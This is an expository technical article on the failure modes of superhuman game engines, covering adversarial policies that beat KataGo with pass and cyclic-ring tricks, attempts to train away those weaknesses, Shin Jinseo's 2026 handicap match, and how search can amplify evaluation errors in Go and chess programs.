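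Adoption is weak evidence that a move is sound, because players also follow authority. Beheim describes an opening move that had been growing more popular and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 the renowned player Go Seigen called it poor, and it soon vanished from professional play. A superhuman program may have similar influence, even when it is wrong.

### How to tell the causes apart

A more direct test is to search the position for longer, including the opponent's best replies. A sound move should keep its value, while a mistake will often lose value as the search reaches the refutation, unless the value head misjudges the whole line. AlphaGo's strange moves could also be plain errors, as in the fourth game against Lee, which AlphaGo lost after Lee's unexpected reply at move 78.

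Longer search won't expose a slack move as a mistake, because the move may be correct for the program's objective. Changing the objective is more informative. If KataGo gives away ten points with its score term off but keeps them with the term on, the objective explains the move.

Comparing the raw policy's choice with the choice after a long search can show whether a strange move depends on search during play. If the policy already ranks the move first, it learned to prefer that move in training. The comparison does not show whether the move is good, since a policy can learn mistakes as well as good new moves.

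A single move can also have more than one cause. Suppose the program estimates a 99% chance of success for the half-point win and 98% for the twenty-point win, so it chooses the half-point win. The 98% estimate is accurate, but the true chance of the half-point win is only 90%. The program gave up the points because of its objective, and the trade made it less safe because the 99% estimate was wrong.

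## Opponents trained to exploit each mode

An opponent can learn to steer games toward positions where a program's estimates are wrong, so that errors that rarely matter in ordinary play decide almost every game. Researchers call such an opponent an adversarial policy and its target the victim. Some adversarial policies beat KataGo's raw policy nearly every time but fail once KataGo searches a few dozen positions per move. Another still wins most of its games when KataGo searches ten million positions per move.

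### Training against a frozen victim

An adversarial policy stands in for a calculation that nobody can carry out in Go. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure how far a policy falls short of perfect play against its worst possible opponent:

$$\delta(\pi) = v^{*} - \min_{\sigma} v(\pi,\sigma)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy under test, $\sigma$ is any possible opponent, $v(\pi,\sigma)$ is the expected result for $\pi$, and $v^{*}$ is the result that perfect play would guarantee. Exploitability is how far the minimum of $v(\pi,\sigma)$ over all $\sigma$ falls below $v^{*}$, averaged over playing Black and White. Finding that minimum exactly requires searching the whole game tree.

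Training an opponent replaces the minimum over all opponent strategies with one particular strategy $\sigma$. The result is a lower bound on exploitability, so a successful attack proves a weakness, but a weakness may still exist if the attack fails. In Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, which are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, neural-network opponents achieved between 86% and 97% of the exact value.

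Timbers and colleagues point out that, by this measure, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They therefore suggest also looking at how much training an attacker needs.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo using modified self-play. Their adversary started from random weights and played against a copy of KataGo with fixed weights. It learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

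The adversary also searches, usually with 600 visits per move. At its own turns in the tree, it uses PUCT. At KataGo's turns, one version of the search draws a move from KataGo's policy head, as if KataGo never searched. Another version, which takes more compute, runs KataGo's own search at each of those turns. For both versions, the attacker must be able to run KataGo's network on any position but doesn't need to read its weights.

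A random player would lose every game to a strong KataGo network and learn little. The researchers therefore trained the adversary against older, weaker networks first, and moved to a newer one whenever its win rate passed a threshold, at first 50%. For their strongest attack, they then gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move.

### Beating KataGo without playing well

The trained adversaries are poor Go players. One of the researchers, a novice, beat both of the main adversaries. The stronger one then played more than 2,300 games against the public over a month on the Go server KGS and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search still modeled human opponents as KataGo, which may have made it lose some games, but the researchers doubt that a better model of people would have helped much.

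Elo ratings cannot describe these results because they depend on strength carrying over from one opponent to the next. The same adversary scored 97% against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which would put it about 620 Elo points above a program already stronger than any human. But the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. A player with more general skill than KataGo would beat the amateurs too, so the adversary's wins must come from something specific to KataGo.

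The small amount of compute needed for the attacks also suggests this. Training the adversary that beats only the raw policy took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Training the one that also beats KataGo with search took 14%, although an earlier version, trained with 7.6%, already won 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

### Weaknesses that a little search removes

The attack that took less compute exploits how a game of Go ends. The game is over when both players pass in turn. People then agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them from capture, and remove them before counting. Computer Go usually follows the Tromp–Taylor rules, which skip that step. Under them, every stone left on the board counts as alive, and an empty area belongs to a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones.

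The pass-adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where they are open to capture. KataGo's raw policy passes without capturing them. The adversary passes too, the scattered stones cancel most of KataGo's territory, and the corner is enough to win.

The opponent trained by Wang and colleagues won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's raw policy. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times and won the three games in which it kept playing. After its last move in each game, its value head estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. KataGo predicted an average lead of about 135 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

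KataGo made a real error in these games, though it concerns a scoring convention more than the play itself. A human referee would have awarded KataGo the games, but the researchers had switched off the features that adapt it to human scoring. The network also receives the rules in force as part of its input, so it lost under rules it had trained on and had been set to follow. However, its training mixed many rule sets, and KataGo's developer estimated that this one made up a few percent of the data, or 10% to 20% if near-equivalents count.

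Search removes it quickly. The table shows the pass-adversary's win rate when it used 200 visits of its own.

| KataGo's visits | Adversary assumes no search | Adversary models KataGo's search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – |
| 8 | 15% | 88% |
| 16 | – | 8% |
| 32 or more | 0% | 0% |

This is probably because the loss follows so soon after the pass. Once the search has tried a pass for KataGo and a pass in reply, the game is over and the search no longer depends on the value head's estimate. At 8 visits this check is still unreliable. An adversary that knows what KataGo's search will choose can wait for the check to fail, which would explain the gap between 15% and 88%. Giving the adversary more visits without a better model of KataGo did not help.

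Even an opponent with no training can exploit the raw policy. Wang and colleagues wrote a simple program that plays random legal moves as close to the edge of the board as it can. As White, it won 45% of games against the same KataGo network's raw policy, which is strong in ordinary play. It almost never won as Black, because most of its wins depended on the points that White receives for moving second. Without search, an older KataGo network lost every game to both the edge player and a player that chose any legal move at random. Searching with four visits per move was enough to stop the edge player from beating the newer network, and it made the older one much harder to beat.

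The researchers also tried fixing the weakness without search. They added a rule that forbids KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves are inside territory that the opponent could never take. The pass-adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. However, the rule can hurt KataGo in standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones, because KataGo can no longer pass to avoid moving first.

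Timbers and colleagues had already found a similar weakness in a version of AlphaZero they trained for Go. Their adversary keeps playing until the board is almost full. Both sides then pass, and AlphaZero, which has predicted a win throughout, loses when the score is counted. Wang and colleagues report that this method wins 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. They estimate that AlphaZero's strength at 800 visits is between that of a top-300 professional and slightly above that of any human.

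Search helped much less here than it did against the pass-adversary. One difference is that Timbers and colleagues increased AlphaZero's search in stages during training, whereas the pass-adversary trained only against KataGo's raw policy. The pass-adversary's failure at 32 visits therefore shows that this particular attack stops working, but it is weaker evidence of what an attacker could find by training against KataGo at 32 visits.

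There is little evidence from chess. Timbers and colleagues' adversary beat an AlphaZero network saved after 50,000 training steps but none saved after 100,000 or more. They suspect that the adversary never won a game against the later networks and so had no wins to learn from. Their chess program was also fairly weak, and could not beat Stockfish above level 5. The later networks may have had no easy weakness, or the adversary may have failed to find one.

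### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary from scratch with the rule against early passing. This time the adversary learned to exploit a weakness in how KataGo evaluates the safety of its own stones.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually escape by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures the whole ring.

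In one game the researchers analyzed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary began the inner group on move 20 and started to surround KataGo's stones on move 74. For more than a hundred moves after that, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. After move 189, it could no longer do so. In most such games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

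The ring shape itself seems to cause the misjudgment. In several test positions, changing one or two stones broke the ring without affecting the best move, the safety of each group or the likely winner. Many KataGo networks evaluated the original and altered positions very differently.

These are the results against KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
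|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

KataGo becomes stronger than any human at roughly 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rows have only 50 games each, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, but the decline from 97% is too large to be chance.

The adversary won these games even though its own search assumed that KataGo would play straight from its policy head. That assumption would have failed if search had very often changed KataGo's moves in the critical positions. Both modes use the same weights, and in these positions they seem to make the same mistake, because the value head, which should correct the policy, also rates the ring as safe.

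Earlier in training, the adversary beat the raw policy by luring it into large groups that were one move from capture. That version won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits because, as with the pass trick, the search could reach the positions in which KataGo's mistake was punished. Toward the end of training, the adversary began to regularly build traps in which the capture came at least three moves after KataGo's last chance to escape, and its win rate against strong search then rose sharply.

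Other Go programs share this weakness. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, which is related to Leela Chess Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, without having trained against either. Those rates are low, but the adversary's search was still modeling the wrong opponent. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, the researcher won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on KGS, and also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. The researcher won another game after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat any opponent.

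### How much search a trapped position needs

The falling win rate suggests that search helps KataGo, but it doesn't show how. Wang and colleagues list three other possible explanations:

- The more KataGo searches, the less accurate the adversary's picture of KataGo becomes, so the adversary makes more mistakes.
- A KataGo with far more search than the adversary met in training is an unfamiliar opponent, and the attack may fail for that reason.
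- A longer search may lead KataGo to form fewer rings in the first place, without making it any better at judging them.

The adversary's mistakes explain part of the decline. In 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, the adversary lost nine, and in five of those it reached a winning position but let KataGo escape. The researchers returned to these five positions and had the adversary model KataGo's search as well as its policy. It then found the winning move in each one, although the amount of modeling needed ranged from 10 to 100,000 visits. Winning those five games would have raised its score from 82% to 92%.

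To separate judgment from these other effects, the researchers fixed the position and varied only the search. They took ten games that KataGo, playing at 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. In each game, the expert found the last position from which KataGo could still have won, and the researchers then gave KataGo more visits at that position.

| Visits | Positions where KataGo preferred a winning move |
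|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

The ring is already there and the adversary doesn't move, so neither the adversary's mistakes nor KataGo's habit of forming rings can affect this result. Search therefore improves KataGo's judgment of trapped positions. The sample is small, though, and the expert chose positions with fairly clear right and wrong moves, which may be easier than most. KataGo had also failed in all ten at the lowest setting, so its number of successes could not fall.

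The fully trained adversary builds deeper traps. In games it won against KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 8.4 moves beforehand, compared with 6.4 in games against weaker search. Each average is from 25 games, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers then chose five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion visits for each, about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other. It still chose a losing move in all five. More search can help KataGo avoid the traps of an adversary trained against weak search, but an adversary trained against stronger search sets traps that KataGo can't avoid with any practical amount of search.

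### Attempts to remove the weakness by training

Better weights might close the gap if more search can't. KataGo's developer began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from them, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 6% of games against the new raw policy and lost all 400 test games against the same network with search. Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the improved networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% against 4,096 visits of search and 17.5% against 100,000, and it still won by capturing rings.

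In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defense on later networks and tried two defenses of their own. The table gives the win rates of newly trained adversaries, all using 600 visits per move.

| KataGo version or substitute | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
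| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, continued from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, continued from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
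| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic, separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

#### Added positions

The gift attack is the only one in the table that does not depend on a ring. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly offers two stones. KataGo plays as if it could capture one stone back, but doing so would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. A dead group of the adversary's stones then comes back to life. KataGo's network has an input that marks moves forbidden for this reason, so it had the information needed to avoid the trap. The attack becomes much less effective as KataGo searches more.

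In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to the training data. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues responded by training another cyclic adversary, which builds a larger, longer ring. It won 75% of its games against the May network at 4,096 visits. Training it, including the earlier adversaries it was built from, took 9% as much compute as training KataGo.

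The networks learned to handle the ring shapes in their training data but did not generalize to slightly different ones. A person who knew how to escape from one of these rings would almost certainly know how to escape from the others.

#### Repeated rounds

A natural response is to keep training against new attacks until the attacker can't find any more shapes to exploit. Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training an adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. In each defensive round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

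With enough search, the final KataGo beat every earlier adversary in all but a few percent of games. But after the researchers trained the adversary for another long stretch, it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Two separate adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096.

That drop might mean that the nine rounds had made KataGo safe from most attacks when it searches deeply. Tseng and colleagues are cautious about this conclusion because progress in training adversaries is hard to predict. For example, the original cyclic adversary improved very little for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat KataGo with strong search. The adversary that continued from the ninth round shows that at least one successful attack remained.

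The hardened KataGo was also weaker than the original, which won 66% of their games at 4,096 visits each. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo against them, which limits how many rounds are practical.

#### A different kind of network

KataGo's developer had suggested that the network's design might be to blame. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighboring patches of the board. Such a network could learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and the rule might fail on a large ring. A transformer can connect distant points directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one to play Go from scratch. At 65,536 visits it reached roughly the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals.

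The cyclic attack worked on the transformer too. The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness can therefore occur without a convolutional design. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely cause is self-play, in which a network meets only opponents that share its own misjudgments. They can't rule out a broader problem with deep learning, or that a much deeper transformer would do better. They also cite concurrent work in which a network combining the two designs handled cyclic positions better than a convolutional network did but still got some wrong.

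The original adversary beat the transformer more often as the transformer grew stronger during training. Wang and colleagues had noticed something similar with a very early KataGo network, which resisted one of the developing attacks better than stronger networks did. The early network did not seem to detect the danger, but it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them happened to save its stones.

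#### What counts as robust

Search makes any program stronger, so a fall in the adversary's win rate is weak evidence that search repairs a particular flaw. Tseng and colleagues therefore use as a baseline the amount of extra search a program needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Each defended program needed more search than that to beat the strongest cyclic adversaries, which beat it more often than a copy with the same weights and an ordinary style would. Additional search worked much better against the gift attack and the two separately trained cyclic attacks.

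They also propose a human standard. A program fails it if a person of ordinary skill could take over from the program at some point in a game it lost and reliably win. Every version they tested fails, because an amateur who took over in time would capture the small group in the middle of the ring.

The gift adversary and the two separately trained ones can beat KataGo without searching more than it does. They use 600 visits to KataGo's 512, but when Tseng and colleagues reduced this to 64, the adversaries still won 55% to 91% of their games. With no search, they won 13% to 29%.

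The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, and the developer began releasing a larger, stronger type of network that same month. The win rates above therefore do not measure how well the KataGo networks of 2025 and 2026 resist new attacks.

### Shin Jinseo's match in 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. He received a two-stone handicap in every game. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap.

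羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, puts that head start at about 17 points. Shin had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Shin still lost the first game heavily.

In the second game, Shin tried to protect his head start. He chose the flying dagger, a long and complicated opening that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo recovered ground in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that at one stage he thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points.

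The deciding game was calmer. The two sides competed for territory without a fierce fight in the middle game, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 (*AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). Shin won by 11.5 points after 221 moves, according to 권's report for a Korean newspaper (*AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, 2026).

Neither account of the games that Shin won mentions a ring or any other trap. He seems to have won by playing ordinary Go very well from a favorable start, so the match is evidence about how much stronger KataGo is than the best human, not about how exploitable it is. According to the Hong Kong report, Shin had a 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game. By that measure, his loss in the first game is more surprising than his two wins. The expert who used the cyclic attack on KGS could win even after giving KataGo a head start of nine stones.

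The two ways of beating KataGo also require opposite attitudes to its judgment. 羊城晚报 observes that when a program leaves an unsettled group undefended, human opponents assume it has an answer ready, so they do best to avoid the fight. The cyclic attack wins in the positions where the program has no answer ready.

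## When search follows an error in its own evaluation

A search favors the moves with the highest estimated values, so it also tends to favor moves whose values are overestimated. The cyclic attack exploits this tendency, but the problem also occurs when nobody is trying to cause it.

### Why the best-looking move looks too good

Suppose a position has twenty equally good moves and the program's estimate for each is off by a random amount. The errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.05, on a scale from 0 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). No single estimate is biased. The highest of the twenty usually is, because a move tends to come out on top with the help of a large positive error. If $v$ is the true value of every move, $\varepsilon_i$ the error for move $i$, $\sigma$ the standard deviation and $n$ the number of moves, then for normally distributed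 errors

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i\,(v+\varepsilon_i)\big] = v + m_n\,\sigma$$

where $m_n$ is the average size of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two moves, 1.87 for twenty and about 2.8 for the 250 legal moves of a typical Go position. With twenty moves, the apparent best therefore looks about 0.09 too good.

If all twenty moves are truly equal, a program that plays the move with the highest estimate overestimates its chances but loses nothing by its choice. If one move is truly better than the other nineteen by 0.05, the program picks it only 23% of the time.

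Search helps by adding evaluations of the positions that follow each move. Averaging 100 independent errors per move cuts the standard deviation to a tenth, and the overestimate falls to about 0.009. But the same network evaluates all those positions, so its errors are often related. If a move leads to a kind of position that the value head overrates, every evaluation below that move contains the same error, and averaging leaves it in place. After $N$ evaluations per move, the standard deviation is

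$$\sigma_N = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{own}}^2}{N}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{shared}}$ describes the error common to all positions below a move and $\sigma_{\text{own}}$ the error particular to each one. In the last row of this table, each contributes half of the original variance.

| | Overestimate with twenty equal moves | Chance of finding a move that is better by 0.05 |
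|---|---|---|
| One evaluation per move | 0.093 | 23% |
| 100 evaluations, independent errors | 0.009 | Nearly 100% |
| 100 evaluations, half the variance shared | 0.066 | 35% |

Raising the number of evaluations from 100 to 10,000 would hardly change the last row. Errors do harm only when they favor one move over another, because an error that raised the values of all twenty moves equally would cancel out in the comparison.

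A real tree search weights its average toward moves that look good by visiting them more often. An overestimated move therefore gets more of the evaluations that might correct it, while an underestimated move gets few visits, so its error can last. The search selects the opponent's replies the same way, favoring those it overrates for the opponent, and this partly offsets the first effect. The prior also constrains which moves get visits, but less as visits accumulate.

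### A correction that came too late

Timbers and colleagues describe a search that largely corrected an overestimate but still chose the wrong move. This happened in Go games where their adversary filled most of the board and then waited for AlphaZero to pass. AlphaZero's network gave passing a very low prior, so the pass did not appear in the search tree until the very end of the game. The value head then rated the position after the pass at 1.0, a certain win, although the pass lost. In one case, the search lowered this estimate to 0.23, but by then the pass had so many visits that AlphaZero played it anyway.

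This can happen because a search never removes a visit from its count. Suppose the first 100 visits to a pass each return a value of 1 and all later ones return 0, while the best alternative averages 0.4. Ignoring the exploration bonus, the search keeps visiting the pass until its average drops below 0.4, just after 250 visits. The alternative then needs about 250 visits to match the pass's visit count. A search that stops after 450 total visits will therefore pass, even though the pass has had the lower average for the last 200.

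Timbers and colleagues guess that self-play produced boards like these only at the start of training, and that the network later forgot how they end. If so, both problems came from the rarity of such boards, which left the policy with little training to pass in those positions and the value head with little recent training on what followed. The evidence is one reported search by their own version of AlphaZero, under computer rules that count dead stones as alive.

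### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo won the first three games of its 2016 match against Lee. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reports that AlphaGo also held a strong position for the first half of the fourth. At move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between two of AlphaGo's black ones in the center. Google put the chance of a player choosing that move at 1 in 10,000, the same as for AlphaGo's own move 37. If the figure for Lee's move also came from the policy network, AlphaGo's search had probably explored the move little or not at all before Lee played it.

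AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake, but its value network still rated it ahead for its next three moves. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that the network's output was about 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87. AlphaGo never recovered and resigned after 180 moves.

Some of AlphaGo's later moves looked more like mistakes than strategies to reporters at the match, according to Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol finally beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*. This may be partly because the search selected moves whose chances it had overestimated. When every move probably loses, the true differences in winning chances are small, so errors in the estimates can easily decide which move ranks highest. AlphaGo also gained nothing by losing narrowly or by winning by a large margin.

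The DeepMind team looked for a bug and found none. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) quotes team member Ioannis Antonoglou as saying the bug was Lee's move. In a statement published by beSUCCESS, David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said it is hard to tell where self-play will leave AlphaGo with "holes in its knowledge", and that internal tests alone rarely find them.

Lee's move may not have been objectively winning. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) reports that Redmond, a professional who had called the move brilliant, reviewed the game and was convinced by the next day that it didn't work. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), AI Sensei ran the game through KataGo, which kept a comfortable lead in the continuation. AlphaGo may therefore have correctly evaluated itself as ahead when Lee played move 78, but misjudged the position after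 its own reply. These reports don't settle whether its priors drew the search away from a better reply or its value network overrated the one it played.

Mistakes of this kind are hard to recognize during a game. One commentator thought AlphaGo repeated the error at move 48 of the fifth game, which it went on to win. Hassabis wrote that an early move in that game looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new idea.

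### Checking an engine against itself

Fortunately, some errors are visible without knowing the right answer. If two positions must have the same value and an engine evaluates them differently, at least one of the evaluations is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied four tests of this kind to Leela:

- When a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should be the same before and after it.
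- When a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.
- When White and Black trade positions, the player to move should have the same chances as before.
- When the engine plays the move it recommends, the evaluation should stay about the same, because it already assumes the best play by both sides.

Leela searched each position for 400 visits and scored it from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The researchers used 400,000 middlegame positions from master-level games for three of the tests. For the rotations and reflections, they generated 200,000 random positions without pawns, with the same set of four pieces on each side. The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount.

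| | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Trading positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large failures are rare, but 0.03% of 400,000 positions is still about 120. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended moving a rook to e8 and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. Its estimate fell to 0% after the move, which let White force checkmate.

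The recommended-move test comes closest to measuring whether search tends to choose overrated moves. If it does, a fresh search after the move should lower the evaluation more often than it raises it. Fluri and colleagues report only the size of the differences, not their direction, so their figures can't confirm that pattern.

They also repeated this test with different amounts of search:

| Visits | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
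|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | Under 0.01% |

The first row is effectively the network without search, and it is by far the least consistent. With 100 visits, the largest failures are about 45 times rarer. Further search helps less, and an eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 visits cuts failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

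Random sampling also misses many of the worst cases. When Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for positions that Leela evaluated inconsistently, they found up to nine times as many large failures, even with 1,600 visits per position. Stockfish, which uses a different kind of search, also failed all four tests in some positions.

Failing the tests is stronger evidence of an error than passing them is of accuracy. If a network overrates a certain structure everywhere on the board and for both colors, its evaluations will agree with each other and still be wrong. The tests are therefore better at finding errors that vary between evaluations than errors shared across them, which averaging doesn't remove.

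### When deeper search decides worse

For Leela, more search made these failures rarer. In some games, however, more search leads to worse decisions, an effect called lookahead pathology. Researchers discovered it in the 1980s while studying minimax search, which values a position by assuming that both players make their best moves.

Looking ahead can add errors. Suppose all twenty of a player's moves lose, and the program mistakes a lost position for a won one 1% of the time. If it looks one move ahead and takes the best result, it is wrong 18% of the time, compared with 1% if it evaluates the current position directly, because misjudging any one of the twenty resulting positions makes the current position look won. Looking ahead can also remove errors, especially when several moves win, so the overall effect depends on the game.

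*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarizes an earlier analysis that found minimax most vulnerable to this pathology under three conditions: players have many moves to choose from, nearby positions have largely unrelated values, and the evaluation can take only a few different values. The paper then examines whether MCTS has the same problem.

To find out, they invented a family of games in which every position is a win for one side. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each of the other moves gives up the win with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. At a rate of 0 every move keeps the win, and at a rate of 1 only one does.

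They generated 500 games for each combination of settings and gave MCTS between 10 and 100,000 visits to choose the first move. Its evaluations were random numbers drawn to resemble Stockfish's scores for won and lost chess positions. The results depended mainly on the critical rate:

- At 1, more search eventually made the choice worse under every setting they tried.
- At 0.9, this happened mostly when players had many moves and the search explored widely.
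- At 0.5, it almost never happened.

Errors in evaluation are not even necessary. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that at a critical rate of 1, MCTS can get worse with more search even if it evaluates every position correctly. Their proof makes the search explore so broadly that it fills the tree level by level. It then averages over positions that good players would never reach, and these averages become nearly the same for right and wrong moves. Their formulas give these shares of winning positions in a game with two moves per turn:

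| Moves ahead | After the right move | After the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

The gap halves with every further move. With twenty moves per turn, it would shrink twentyfold each time.

The proof needs an exploration constant of at least

$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}}$$

which is about 330 for a search of 100 visits, far more than any normal setting. In the experiments, however, the effect often appeared at much lower values.

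Critical rates are also high in chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated them with Stockfish and found that 40% to 50% were above 0.9. Yet pathology does not seem to be widespread in chess, and Braun's engine gained strength at every increase in search up to 100,000 visits. One reason is that neighboring chess positions usually have related values. A player who is a rook ahead will still be a rook ahead after most sequences of moves, so deeper positions provide useful evidence about the current one. In earlier models of minimax, this kind of correlation was enough to remove the pathology.

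Chess also mixes harsh positions with forgiving ones. By move 18, most of the estimated critical rates were either below 0.1 or above 0.9, whereas each artificial game kept one rate throughout. The MCTS in these experiments had no policy network, so it initially treated all moves alike. A program like Leela concentrates on plausible moves, so its search resembles the level-by-level tree in the proof even less. These differences don't rule out pathology in particular positions, and the earlier analysis found it in some parts of chess.

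Search traps are a more familiar problem. A shallow trap is a position in which the opponent has a short forced win, and Nguyen and Ramanujan cite earlier work showing that MCTS tends to misjudge such positions. The reason is again averaging. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies, of which one wins at once and the others leave the player with a value of 0.60. If the search visits all of them equally, the average is 0.58, so the trap barely lowers the estimate. The estimate becomes accurate only once the search concentrates its visits on the winning reply, which happens sooner if that reply has a high prior. Leela's rook move to e8 looks like a trap of this kind.

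More search eventually reveals a shallow trap, but in lookahead pathology it makes the choice of move worse. KataGo's failure to escape a ring after a billion visits fits neither case, because the extra search neither corrected the choice nor made it worse.

### Comparison with perfect play

In games small enough to solve, researchers can count a program's errors exactly. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp and compared the programs' moves with those of perfect solvers. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with everything below and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned square in the top left corner loses.

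They trained a second version of each program, with an extra penalty when the policy gave low probability to the solver's best moves, and left the search unchanged. The table covers 60 self-play games for each program, plus a smaller test on positions reached by random moves.

| | Games without an error | Best moves in full games | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, standard | 0 of 60 | 78.5% | 58.9% |
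| Connect Four, solver-trained | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp 9×10, standard | 0 of 60 | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp 9×10, solver-trained | 34 of 60 | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11, standard | 0 of 60 | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Chomp 10×11, solver-trained | 60 of 60 | 100% | 82.9% |

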